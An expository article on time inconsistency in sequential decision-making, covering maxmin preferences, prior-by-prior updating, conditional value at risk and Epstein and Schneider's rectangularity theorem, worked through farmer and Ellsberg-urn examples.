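# Time inconsistency and rectangularity in worst-case and risk-averse sequential decisions

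## Sequential decisions, worst-case rules and tail-risk rules

In decision theory, an agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan, then learns something the plan already allowed for, and now prefers a different course of action. Impatience and changing tastes are familiar causes, and the rule the agent uses to score its plans is a less familiar one. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent. An agent may be time-inconsistent if it scores each plan by its worst case over several probability models, or only by the average of the plan's worst outcomes. Rectangularity, a condition on the set of models, removes the problem for worst-case rules but makes the agent more pessimistic. Economists, statisticians and engineers have all studied these questions, often under different names but with a few shared tools.

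### Event trees and plans

A farmer will hear a seasonal forecast, wet or dry, and must then either plant a field or lease it out for the year. Leasing gives the farmer a utility of 5 for certain, while planting gives 10 if the season is good and 0 if it is bad. The farmer assigns probability 0.48 to a wet forecast and a good season, 0.12 to wet and bad, 0.12 to dry and good, and 0.28 to dry and bad.

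An event tree for this problem forks first at the forecast and then at the season, and each path from root to tip is one complete history. Before the forecast, the farmer cannot tell the four paths apart. After it, she knows which two remain possible, and after the season she knows which one occurred. A filtration records what the agent can distinguish at each date. It is a sequence of partitions of the possible histories, each at least as fine as the one before. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), which gave rectangularity its general form, fixes the filtration at the outset. This matters because a set of beliefs can be rectangular under one order of observations but not under another.

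A plan, which engineers call a policy, assigns an action to every point in the tree where the agent may have to act. The farmer has four possible plans.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser keeps to its plan

Planting after a wet forecast and leasing after a dry one has expected utility 0.48 × 10 + 0.40 × 5 = 6.8. Always planting gives 6, always leasing gives 5, and leasing after a wet forecast but planting after a dry one gives 4.2. So the farmer intends to plant if the forecast is wet and lease if it is dry.

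If the forecast is wet, the probability of a good season is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 by Bayes' rule. Planting is then worth 8 and the lease 5, so she plants, as she planned. If the forecast is dry, the probability is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. Planting is then worth only 3, so she chooses the lease, also as planned.

The numbers could have been different and she would still have kept to her plan. By the law of iterated expectations, the expected utility of any plan $f$ is a weighted average of what it is worth on each branch:

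$$E[u(f)] = P(\text{wet})\,E[u(f)\mid\text{wet}] + P(\text{dry})\,E[u(f)\mid\text{dry}].$$

The first term depends only on what the farmer does after a wet forecast, the second only on what she does after a dry one, and her later choices cannot change the weights 0.6 and 0.4. To make the sum as large as possible she must make each conditional expectation as large as possible, and these are exactly the quantities she will maximise once she has heard the forecast and updated. Leasing after a wet forecast would lose 3 on that branch and so 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 overall, which is the gap between 6.8 and 5. (An observation with probability zero gets no weight, so an optimal plan could prescribe anything after it. Epstein and Schneider assume such observations away for simplicity.)

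This argument depends on Bayes' rule. A farmer who ignored a dry forecast and held to 0.60, the overall probability of a good season, would value planting at 6, so she would plant, against her own plan. Epstein and Schneider state the general result that if an agent's preferences at every point in the tree follow expected utility, they are dynamically consistent if and only if the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

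Dynamic consistency means that if an agent will prefer one plan to another whatever it learns next, it already prefers that plan now. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, distinguish this from time consistency, which means that a plan is optimal beforehand if and only if it is optimal after every observation. Neither property implies the other in general. An expected-utility maximiser who updates by Bayes' rule has both, provided every observation is possible. It also satisfies consequentialism, which requires that later preferences not depend on what would have happened on branches the agent can no longer reach.

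Richard Bellman turned the property into a method. His principle of optimality, stated in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), is that whatever the starting state and the first decisions, the later decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state reached. An agent for which this holds can plan backwards by solving the last decisions, replacing each with its value, and then moving to the decisions before them. For the farmer, this gives values of 8 at the wet node and 5 at the dry node, so the value at the root is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. A tree with ten yes-or-no observations in a row and two actions after each has 2,046 decision points but $2^{2046}$ plans, so solving each decision once takes far less computation than comparing every plan.

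### Markov decision processes

Even so, trees grow quickly, and many long problems pass through the same situations again and again. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem compactly. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, rewards $r(s,a,s')$, and a distribution over starting states. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

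$$E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached the current state.

A policy may in principle depend on the whole history and may involve randomising. In an ordinary MDP the agent needs neither. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that some policy which always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, and optimal from every starting state at once. Its value in each state solves the Bellman equation:

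$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

If we start from any guess for $v$ and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the unique solution.

Grand-Clément's smallest example has a start state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The good and bad states both lead straight back to the start. An action that reaches the good state with probability $q$ is worth $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$ if the agent takes it every time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 3.79 for $q = 0.8$ and about 0.95 for $q = 0.2$.

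The discussion so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In practice, planners have to estimate them, and the policy with the highest estimated return tends to be one whose return they have overestimated. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, point to this "optimizer's curse" and add that in sequential problems the mistaken belief persists over the whole planning period. This is one practical reason to plan for a range of models.

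### Ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity, the agent cannot settle on one probability distribution and works with a set of them, called the prior set. For example, suppose an urn of the kind Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green, in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red.

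In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave foundations for a rule that does fit. Write $\mathcal P$ for the prior set and $u$ for the utility function. The value of an option $f$ is its lowest expected utility over the set,

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P[u(f)],$$

and the maxmin rule picks the option with the highest $V$. Let every mix of blue and green be possible. A bet that pays 10 on red is then worth 3.33, and one on blue is worth 0, because the urn may contain no blue balls. "Blue or green" is worth 6.67 and "red or green" only 3.33. These values match the common choices.

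Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from conditions on preferences, most of them standard, such as a complete and transitive ranking. Certainty independence, which is weaker than its counterpart in expected utility theory, requires that mixing two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In the urn, bets on blue and on green are worth 0 each, but a half-and-half mixture is worth 3.33 because it yields 5 on either colour. Under expected utility, mixing two equally valued options cannot produce such a gain. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent meets the conditions exactly when it ranks options by the formula, for some utility function and some closed and convex prior set. If the agent is not indifferent among all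 options, its preferences also determine the set uniquely.

The maxmin rule takes the minimum over distributions, not outcomes, so how pessimistic the agent is depends on the set of distributions. If the set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to expected utility, and if it contains every distribution, the choice depends only on the worst outcome. Grünwald and Halpern think the charge of pessimism is somewhat exaggerated, because the worst-case choice often matches that of an expected-utility maximiser with a maximum-entropy prior, which is roughly the least committal distribution compatible with what the agent knows.

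Applying the same rule to an MDP whose transition probabilities lie somewhere in a given "uncertainty set" gives a robust MDP. Ou and Bi write its objective as the maximum over policies of the minimum expected return over the uncertainty set.

### Updating a set of priors

A maxmin agent also needs a way to learn. Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, after discarding any that gave the observation probability zero:

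$$\mathcal P_x=\{P(\cdot\mid x): P\in\mathcal P,\ P(x)>0\}.$$

The agent then applies the maxmin rule to the updated set. Suppose the farmer takes a second model, $Q$, as seriously as her first, $P$. Under $Q$ a wet forecast has probability 0.4, and a good season has probability 0.6 after a wet forecast and 0.2 after a dry one.

| Plan | Expected utility under $P$ | Expected utility under $Q$ | Maxmin value |
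|---|---|---|---|
| Plant if wet, lease if dry | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always lease | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always plant | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lease if wet, plant if dry | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The best plan is the same as before. After a wet forecast, the updated probabilities of a good season are 0.8 and 0.6, so planting is worth at least 6 and she plants. After a dry forecast, they are 0.3 and 0.2, so planting is worth only 2 in the worst case and she leases. This maxmin agent therefore keeps to her plan. The case is easy because $Q$ is a worst case for every plan and remains the worst case after either forecast, so she behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who believes $Q$.

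According to *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), prior-by-prior updating, or "full Bayesian" updating, has received the most attention in applications. One alternative, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that assigned the observation the highest probability. After a wet forecast, the farmer would keep only $P$, which assigned "wet" a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 under $Q$. Planting would then be worth 8 to her instead of 6.

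*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) traces the axiomatic case for the prior-by-prior rule to work by Pires in 2002. The idea is that if an option will be worth a sure amount $x$ once the agent learns an event has occurred, then a plan that delivers the option in that event and $x$ otherwise must be worth $x$ now. The farmer satisfies this condition. Planting is worth 6 to her after a wet forecast, and a plan that plants after "wet" and pays a sure 6 after "dry" has expected utility 7.2 under $P$ and 6 under $Q$, so its maxmin value is 6. The condition is modest because it only compares options with sure amounts. It does not require the agent to stick to an entire plan after learning the event.

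### Conditional value at risk

An agent may know the probabilities perfectly well and still care most about bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Much of the literature on risk measures deals in losses and averages the largest ones. Here outcomes are gains, so the tail consists of the smallest. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same convention and defines CVaR through the quantiles of a random gain $Z$. With $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)$ (the "value at risk") for the smallest $z$ such that $Z\le z$ has probability at least $\beta$,

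$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)\,d\beta.$$

Let $Z$ be 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9, and take $\alpha = 0.2$. The worst fifth of the probability consists of the tenth on which $Z$ is 0 and another tenth on which it is 10, so CVaR is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5. CVaR equals the mean, 9, when $\alpha = 1$, and is 0 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.1.

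A common shorthand describes CVaR as the expected gain given that the gain is at most the $\alpha$-quantile. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) warns that this works as intended only for continuous distributions. In the example, the 0.2-quantile is 10 and $Z$ never exceeds 10, so the shorthand gives the mean of $Z$, which is 9. The integral avoids this error because it counts only enough of the probability at 10 to fill the worst fifth.

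CVaR has a second definition, its dual form, which Grand-Clément gives for finitely many outcomes $\omega$ with reference probabilities $P(\omega)$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\big\{E_Q[Z] : 0\le Q(\omega)\le P(\omega)/\alpha \ \text{for every } \omega\big\},$$

where $Q$ ranges over probability distributions. In words, CVaR is the lowest expectation over all distributions whose density relative to the reference is at most $1/\alpha$. At level 0.2 a distribution in this set may make any outcome up to five times as likely as the reference does. The lowest expectation comes from raising the probability of 0 as far as the cap allows, from 0.1 to 0.5, and leaving the other 0.5 on 10. The result is again 5. For continuous gains, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) shows, the worst density is exactly $1/\alpha$ on the tail and 0 elsewhere.

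Every "coherent" risk measure, not only CVaR, has a dual form as a minimum of expectations over a closed, convex set of distributions. A coherent measure never falls when every outcome improves, shifts one for one with a sure payment, scales with the stakes, and does not penalise mixing.

An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore also a worst-case agent, although it has no doubt about $P$ and the set represents its attitude to bad outcomes. In an MDP the set also changes with the policy, because the policy helps to determine the reference distribution over histories. Both rules value a plan by a minimum over a set of distributions, so the expected-utility argument may not apply to them. That argument needs a single distribution that weighs the branches at the root and supplies the beliefs on every branch. The minimum may be attained at one distribution at the root and at a different one after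 a wet forecast, and then the best plan as a whole need not consist of the best action on each branch. The remaining question is which sets and tail levels ensure that the agent keeps to its plan whatever the payoffs.

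## How a worst-case agent comes to reject its own plan

Epstein and Schneider show with a small extension of the Ellsberg urn how a maxmin agent can turn against its own plan. The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. This time the bettor knows a little about the mix. She puts the probability of blue, $p$, somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2, which means 15 to 45 blue balls out of 90. With the colours in the order red, blue, green, her prior set is

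$$\mathcal P=\{(\tfrac13,\;p,\;\tfrac23-p):\ \tfrac16\le p\le\tfrac12\}.$$

Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is green. She learns the exact colour only later. Bet $f$ pays 1 on red or green, bet $g$ pays 1 on blue or green, and her utility equals the payoff. Both bets pay 1 on green, so choosing between them means choosing whether to bet on red or blue if the ball is not green.

Before the announcement, $f$ has expected utility $1-p$, which is 1/2 in the worst case, $p=1/2$. Bet $g$ wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, so its expected utility is 2/3, and she prefers $g$.

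Now she hears "not green". By Bayes' rule, the probability of blue becomes $p/(1/3+p)$, which ranges from 1/3 (at $p=1/6$) to 3/5 (at $p=1/2$). Bet $f$ can now win only on red, so its worst-case value is 2/5. Bet $g$ can win only on blue, so its worst-case value is 1/3, and she prefers $f$.

| | Value of $f$ | Value of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After "not green" | 2/5 | 1/3 |
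| After "green" | 1 | 1 |

So $f$ will look at least as good as $g$ whatever she hears. She can work this out before the announcement, yet at that point she prefers $g$. If she can delay the choice until after the announcement, she will plan to bet on blue but then bet on red.

The reversal occurs for any range of $p$ that is symmetric around 1/3, however narrow. Suppose $p$ runs from $1/3-\varepsilon$ to $1/3+\varepsilon$, with $0<\varepsilon\le 1/3$. Beforehand, $f$ is worth $2/3-\varepsilon$ and $g$ is still worth 2/3. After "not green", $f$ is worth $1/(2+3\varepsilon)$ and $g$ is worth $(1-3\varepsilon)/(2-3\varepsilon)$, which is smaller. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn that amounts to $\varepsilon=1/12$, so after "not green" $f$ is worth 4/9 and $g$ is worth 3/7.

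### The lost hedge

Before the announcement, the payoff on green protects $g$ against a shortage of blue balls, because the total of blue and green is fixed and one fewer blue ball means one more green ball. After hearing "not green", the bettor knows that she will not receive the green payoff, so $g$ becomes an unhedged bet on blue, whose share she does not know.

The same thing shows up in the worst-case distributions. After "not green", the worst case for $g$ is the urn with 15 blue balls, where its expectation is 1/3. But that urn also has 45 green balls, so "green" had a probability of 1/2, and the overall expectation of $g$ is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. In the urn with 45 blue balls, it is also 5/6 × 3/5 + 1/6 × 1 = 2/3. At the root she counts both branches, so the lower expectation of $g$ after "not green" in the 15-blue urn is offset by the higher probability of "green". After the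 announcement she counts only the "not green" branch, so she judges $g$ by the 15-blue urn. She judges $f$ by the 45-blue urn at both dates.

For an expected-utility maximiser, the value of a plan is the average of its values on the branches. A maxmin agent has only an inequality. Write $V(f)$ for the value of a plan beforehand and $V_x(f)$ for its value after observation $x$, when the agent has updated prior by prior. Then

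$$V(f)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_x P(x)\,V_x(f),$$

because on the right each branch may have a worst case of its own. For bet $f$ in the urn both sides equal 1/2. For $g$ the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 5/6 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1 = 4/9. That second figure combines the announcement probabilities of the 45-blue urn with the share of blue in the 15-blue urn, and no urn in her set has both. (A rectangular set would contain such combinations, and the two sides would then be equal.)

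If this explanation is right, removing the hedge should remove the reversal, and it does. If green pays 0 instead of 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 beforehand and a bet on blue 1/6. After "not green" they are worth 2/5 and 1/3, as before, so she prefers red throughout. The problem also disappears if we keep the original bets but she learns whether the ball is red. After "not red", $g$ is certain to win and $f$ is worth 1/4. After "red", $f$ wins and $g$ loses. She knows the exact probabilities of the two announcements, and weighting the values by them gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 for $f$ and 2/3 for $g$, the same as at the root.

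### Dynamic consistency, time consistency and consequentialism

This section concerns three properties, which do not always have the same names in the literature. The first two definitions below follow Grünwald and Halpern, but use gains where they use losses.

*Dynamic consistency* requires that, for every pair of plans $f$ and $g$, if $V_x(f)\ge V_x(g)$ for every possible observation $x$, then $V(f)\ge V(g)$, and that $V(f)>V(g)$ if $V_x(f)>V_x(g)$ for every possible $x$. Epstein and Schneider use a slightly stronger version, which requires $V(f)>V(g)$ whenever the agent weakly prefers $f$ after every observation and strictly prefers it after at least one that the agent does not rule out. The agent's preferences in the urn example violate even the weaker version.

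*Time consistency* concerns only the best plans. A decision problem is time-consistent if a plan maximises $V$ exactly when it maximises $V_x$ after every possible $x$. It is weakly time-consistent if any plan that is best after every observation is also best beforehand. With $f$ and $g$ as the only options, the urn problem also fails weak time consistency, because $f$ is best after either announcement but $g$ is best before.

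*Consequentialism* requires the agent, after an observation, to be indifferent between two plans that lead to the same results on every history still possible. Prior-by-prior updating has this property because $V_x$ depends only on the updated set, so the bettor stops counting the payoff on green.

Hanany and Klibanoff use the name "dynamic consistency" for a condition closer to time consistency. If an agent has chosen a plan from a feasible set, then after an event the plan must remain at least as good as every feasible alternative that agrees with it outside that event. The condition does not restrict how the agent ranks plans it did not choose.

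Dynamic consistency implies weak time consistency, since a plan that beats every other plan after every observation must also beat them all beforehand. It does not imply full time consistency, as Grünwald and Halpern show with a counterexample. The agent sees $X$, guesses whether $Y$ is 0, 1 or 2, and scores 1 for a right guess. Under one model, $X$ is always 0 and all values of $Y$ are equally likely. Under the other, $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After $X=0$ all values of $Y$ are again equally likely, but after $X=1$ the value 0 has probability 1/2 and the value 1 has probability 2/5. Every plan has an expected score of 1/3 under the first model, so a plan to guess 1 after $X=1$ has the same worst-case expected score beforehand as a plan to guess 0. Once the agent sees $X=1$, only the second model remains, and the plan to guess 1 is no longer optimal. Yet no two plans have switched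 order in the way that dynamic consistency forbids. The example requires an observation that is impossible under one of the models. It also violates Epstein and Schneider's stronger version of dynamic consistency, which Grünwald and Halpern show is enough for full time consistency.

Time consistency does not imply dynamic consistency either. Suppose the bettor also has a third option that pays 2 on red or blue and 1 on green. She will take it whether we ask her before or after the announcement, so the problem is time-consistent. Her preferences are still dynamically inconsistent, because her ranking of $f$ and $g$ reverses even though the reversal no longer affects her choice.

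Dynamic consistency is more demanding than weak time consistency, even if we require both in every problem with a given prior set. Grünwald and Halpern also claim that the two then coincide, but one of their own examples contradicts this. Let $X$ be a fair coin, and let the agent have two models, one in which $Y$ is certainly 0 and one in which it is certainly 1, whatever the coin shows. They prove that every two-action problem with this prior set is weakly time-consistent, and their argument works for any number of actions. Now let the agent guess $Y$. Guessing 0 on heads and 1 on tails is right half the time under both models, so it is worth 1/2 beforehand, but its worst case after either result is 0. Guessing 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise is worth 1/4 at both dates. The second plan is better after either result, yet the first is better beforehand, which violates dynamic consistency.

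### Why a different updating rule does not help

An argument by Hanany and Klibanoff, which carries over directly to this urn, shows that prior-by-prior updating is not why the bettor rejects its own plan. The argument compares two versions of the problem, one in which green pays 1 and one in which it pays 0. Beforehand the bettor makes the usual Ellsberg choices, preferring blue in the first version (2/3 against 1/2) and red in the second (1/3 against 1/6).

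After "not green", the two problems are identical, so consequentialism requires her to have the same preference between red and blue in both. After "green", the choice makes no difference. If she likes red at least as much as blue after "not green", dynamic consistency requires her to like $f$ at least as much as $g$ beforehand, and she does not. If she instead prefers blue, it requires her to like blue at least as much as red beforehand in the second version, and again she does not. So as long as she has the Ellsberg preferences at the root, she must violate one of the two principles, however she updates and whether or not she still uses the maxmin rule after the announcement.

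Epstein and Schneider's main theorem gives the general result. Suppose an agent uses the maxmin rule at every point of the tree, with closed and convex sets of distributions that give every history positive probability. The agent then satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism if and only if its prior set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. With any other prior set, one of the two principles fails for some pair of plans, though this may not matter in a particular problem. For example, the farmer with two models kept to her plan although her set was not rectangular.

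Authors disagree about which principle to give up. Epstein and Schneider find the preference for $g$ intuitive in a static problem, and arguably in this one too, and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They think the problem arises only in cases like the urn, where people have firm intuitions about bets that the next piece of news will not settle. Hanany and Klibanoff keep the Ellsberg choices and the plan, and let later preferences depend on the original problem.

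People's behaviour does not settle the matter. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) reports an experiment in which subjects made choices about a variant of the three-colour urn before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. As the theory predicts, most ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one of them.

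### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern defend the maxmin agent differently. In their example, she sees $X$ and then guesses $Y$, each of which is 0 or 1. A right guess scores 1. Her prior set contains every joint distribution in which $Y=1$ has probability 2/3, so she knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related.

Before she observes $X$, her best plan is to guess 1 whatever she sees, which is right with probability 2/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan has a better worst case, because $X$ and $Y$ are independent under at least one of these distributions, and then seeing $X$ doesn't help. Once she sees that $X=0$, the probability of $Y=1$ could be anything from 0, if $X=0$ occurs only with $Y=0$, to 1, if it occurs only with $Y=1$. The same holds if she sees $X=1$. Each guess now has a worst case of 0, and the best she can do is toss a fair coin, which is right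 half the time. So she plans to guess 1, knowing that she will toss a coin instead whatever she observes. The literature calls this effect dilation, because the probability of $Y=1$, which she knew exactly, widens to an interval whichever value of $X$ occurs.

If the bettor with the urn had a fair coin, she would also toss it after "not green" to choose between red and blue. This wins with probability 1/2 whatever the mix, which beats both 2/5 and 1/3. Beforehand, the plan to do so is worth only 7/12, less than the 2/3 for $g$.

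To explain such changes of mind, Grünwald and Halpern imagine that the agent plays a zero-sum game against a bookie. In the first version, the bookie picks a distribution from the prior set, chance draws $X$, both players see it, the agent guesses, and chance draws $Y$ from the distribution the bookie picked. In the second version, both players see $X$ before the bookie picks a distribution, and he may pick any in the set that gave the observed value a positive probability. Grünwald and Halpern prove that in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent follows the ex ante optimal plan in the first version and the maxmin rule with prior-by-prior updating in the second.

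In the example, the bookie who moves first has to keep the overall probability of $Y=1$ at 2/3. If he makes $Y=1$ rare after $X=0$, he must make it common after $X=1$, so an agent who always guesses 1 is still right with probability 2/3. The bookie who waits until $X$ is known can ignore the branch that did not occur and set the probability of $Y=1$ to 1/2 on the branch that did. The agent is then right with probability only 1/2. Both players learn $X$, but the bookie benefits more from it, so in this game the chance to observe $X$ can leave the agent worse off. *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency* (Ozdenoren and Peck, 2008) independently gives a similar account of Ellsberg problems, with "malevolent nature" as the bookie.

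### Is the agent playing two different games?

Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent is careful about which game is being played. If the bookie moves first, the ex ante optimal plan is right both before and after the observation. If he moves second, the coin toss is right at both times.

This account explains the reversal well but does not justify it. An agent who sticks to either game throughout never changes her mind. The reversal happens when she first evaluates plans as if the bookie had already moved and then, once she has seen $X$, as if he were still to move. Nobody can change the mix in an urn after the draw, so only the first game applies, and the bettor should stay with blue.

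Another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples shows how much evidence the agent can ignore when she switches. I set their parameter to 0.1. Under one model, $X=0$ has probability 0.9, and $Y=1$ has probability 0.9 after $X=0$ and 0.1 after $X=1$. The other model swaps the roles of $X=0$ and $X=1$. Always guessing $Y=1$ is right with probability 0.82 under both. If the agent sees $X=0$, which is nine times as likely under the first model as under the second, prior-by-prior updating still gives the first model no extra weight, so she tosses a coin to guess $Y$. She has ignored good evidence about which model the bookie chose if he chose it before $X$ was drawn, but not if he chooses it after she sees $X$.

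The diagnosis also does not resolve the conflict between the two principles. To play the first game correctly after "not green", the bettor has to give up consequentialism and remember that green would have paid 1, because if green had paid 0 she ought to bet on red. If she instead plays the second game from the start, she has to value $g$ below $f$ beforehand, which means losing the Ellsberg preference that the prior set was meant to capture.

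Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents face no bookie. These agents do not know which distribution in the set is the true one, and the choice of game depends on what the set represents. If it describes a single unknown fact, such as the contents of an urn, the first game is the better model. If the unknowns on different branches are unrelated, an accurate prior set would already contain every combination of them, and the agent would have no reason to change her plan in either game. The second game with a non-rectangular set seems to fit only an opponent who actually reacts to the observation.

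Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, supports this reading with an example from statistics. An official must decide whether to approve a policy. Its effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population lies within 1 of that. The official also believes that the average effect in the target population is exactly 0, so before she sees any data, always approving is worth 0 under every prior in her set. Once the data reveal the effect in the study population, the worst case in the target population is 1 if that effect is 2 and −3 if it is −2, which averages to −1. An official who reasons from these later worst cases will reject the policy as if its average effect could be −1, although no prior in her set allows this. Lim takes the ex ante criterion as the benchmark and would accept the conditional one only where it adds no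 beliefs outside the original set. Lim also notes that statisticians have reached little consensus on when to use each criterion.

Real people may suspect an opponent. *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015) challenges the usual assumption that subjects in Ellsberg experiments see a one-person decision problem. A subject who thinks the experimenter is working against her may have reasons for her choices that the prior set alone does not capture.

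Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues instead that the agent and the theorist have different event trees in mind. In Hill's version of the urn, an investor knows that a new drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. The company then tells her whether performance is bad. The standard argument assumes that she expected exactly this report. If she thought the company might also say nothing, her original choice had to cover both situations. She may then prefer one bet after the report and the other after silence, so whichever she prefers beforehand agrees with one of these later preferences. Hill proves that if an agent is dynamically consistent over the theorist's tree, her prior set must essentially be rectangular. A dynamically consistent agent with Ellsberg preferences must therefore have a different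 tree in mind.

This may well explain some apparent reversals, because outside the laboratory people seldom know what news to expect. It works less well for Epstein and Schneider's urn, where the bettor knows that she will hear "green" or "not green". Hill could reply that her preferences reveal a different tree, but that inference assumes that a maxmin agent like her is dynamically consistent, which is the point in dispute.

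## Rectangular sets of probabilities

The bettor with the urn rejects her own plan because her prior set links the branches of her tree, so that fewer blue balls mean more green ones. A rectangular set has no such links. It contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' later beliefs, which may come from a different member on each branch.

Each of the farmer's two models consists of three numbers: the probability of a wet forecast (0.6 in the first model, 0.4 in the second), of a good season after a wet forecast (0.8 and 0.6), and of a good season after a dry one (0.3 and 0.2). Her prior set contains only two of the eight possible combinations of these numbers, while a rectangular set with the same numbers contains all eight. For example, it includes a combination in which a wet forecast has probability 0.4, as in her second model, but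 a good season after a wet forecast has probability 0.8, as in her first.

### The definition

Epstein and Schneider define rectangularity for any event tree. Let $\mathcal P_t(\omega)$ be the set of updated distributions at date $t$ on history $\omega$. Let $\mathcal P_t^{+1}(\omega)$ be the set of one-step-ahead beliefs, which are the same distributions restricted to what the agent will learn by date $t+1$. The prior set is rectangular if, for every $t$ and $\omega$,

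$$\mathcal P_t(\omega)=\Big\{\int p_{t+1}(\omega')\,dm(\omega')\;:\; m\in\mathcal P_t^{+1}(\omega),\ \ p_{t+1}(\omega')\in\mathcal P_{t+1}(\omega')\ \text{for all }\omega'\Big\}.$$

Here $m$ gives the probabilities of the next observations, and $p_{t+1}(\omega')$ gives the agent's beliefs after each of them. If $m$ and all the $p_{t+1}(\omega')$ come from the same prior, the integral recovers that prior, so the right-hand side contains the left-hand side for any prior set. The set is rectangular if it also contains every mixture whose parts come from different priors. A single distribution is therefore always rectangular.

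Rectangularity allows any set of one-step-ahead beliefs at each point in the tree. Each choice of these sets determines exactly one rectangular set, which consists of all the distributions whose one-step-ahead beliefs lie in the chosen sets. It is the largest set with those one-step-ahead beliefs. But rectangularity excludes knowledge about how the steps are related, such as knowing that two unknown probabilities are equal or that they add up to a given number.

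### The theorem

Epstein and Schneider's theorem is about an agent who receives something in each period, perhaps by lottery, and ranks plans at every point in the tree. They impose five axioms on these rankings.

The first axiom, conditional preference, amounts to consequentialism. The second requires each ranking to satisfy the Gilboa–Schmeidler conditions, adapted to payoffs over time. The third, risk preference, applies only to lotteries with known odds and requires the agent to trade off lotteries in two successive periods the same way at every date and after every history. The fourth is Epstein and Schneider's own, stronger version of dynamic consistency. The fifth, full support, requires every event in the tree to matter to the agent at the start.

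An agent satisfies all five exactly when there are a discount factor $\beta>0$, a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex and rectangular prior set, whose members all give every history positive probability, such that the agent ranks plans $h$ at each point by

$$V_t(h,\omega)=\min_{m\in\mathcal P_t(\omega)}E_m\Big[\sum_{\tau\ge t}\beta^{\tau-t}u(h_\tau)\Big].$$

The sets $\mathcal P_t(\omega)$ come from prior-by-prior updating. The preferences determine $\beta$ and the prior set uniquely, and determine $u$ up to its origin and unit. For a maxmin agent who satisfies consequentialism, dynamic consistency therefore amounts to having a rectangular set and updating it prior by prior. The axioms do not include an updating rule, which Epstein and Schneider consider an advantage because theorists had proposed several rules for sets of priors without agreeing on one.

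With a rectangular set the agent can take the minimum one step at a time:

$$V_t(h,\omega)=u(h_t(\omega))+\beta\min_{m\in\mathcal P_t^{+1}(\omega)}E_m\big[V_{t+1}(h)\big].$$

If an adversary picks the distribution from a rectangular set, he can pick the worst beliefs on each branch without limiting his choices on the others, and then pick the worst probabilities for the branches themselves. Choosing in these stages gives the same result as choosing a whole distribution at once. Dynamic consistency follows because today's value never falls when the values on the branches rise. The agent can therefore plan backwards, as Bellman's method requires, using only the one-step-ahead beliefs, without writing down the prior set.

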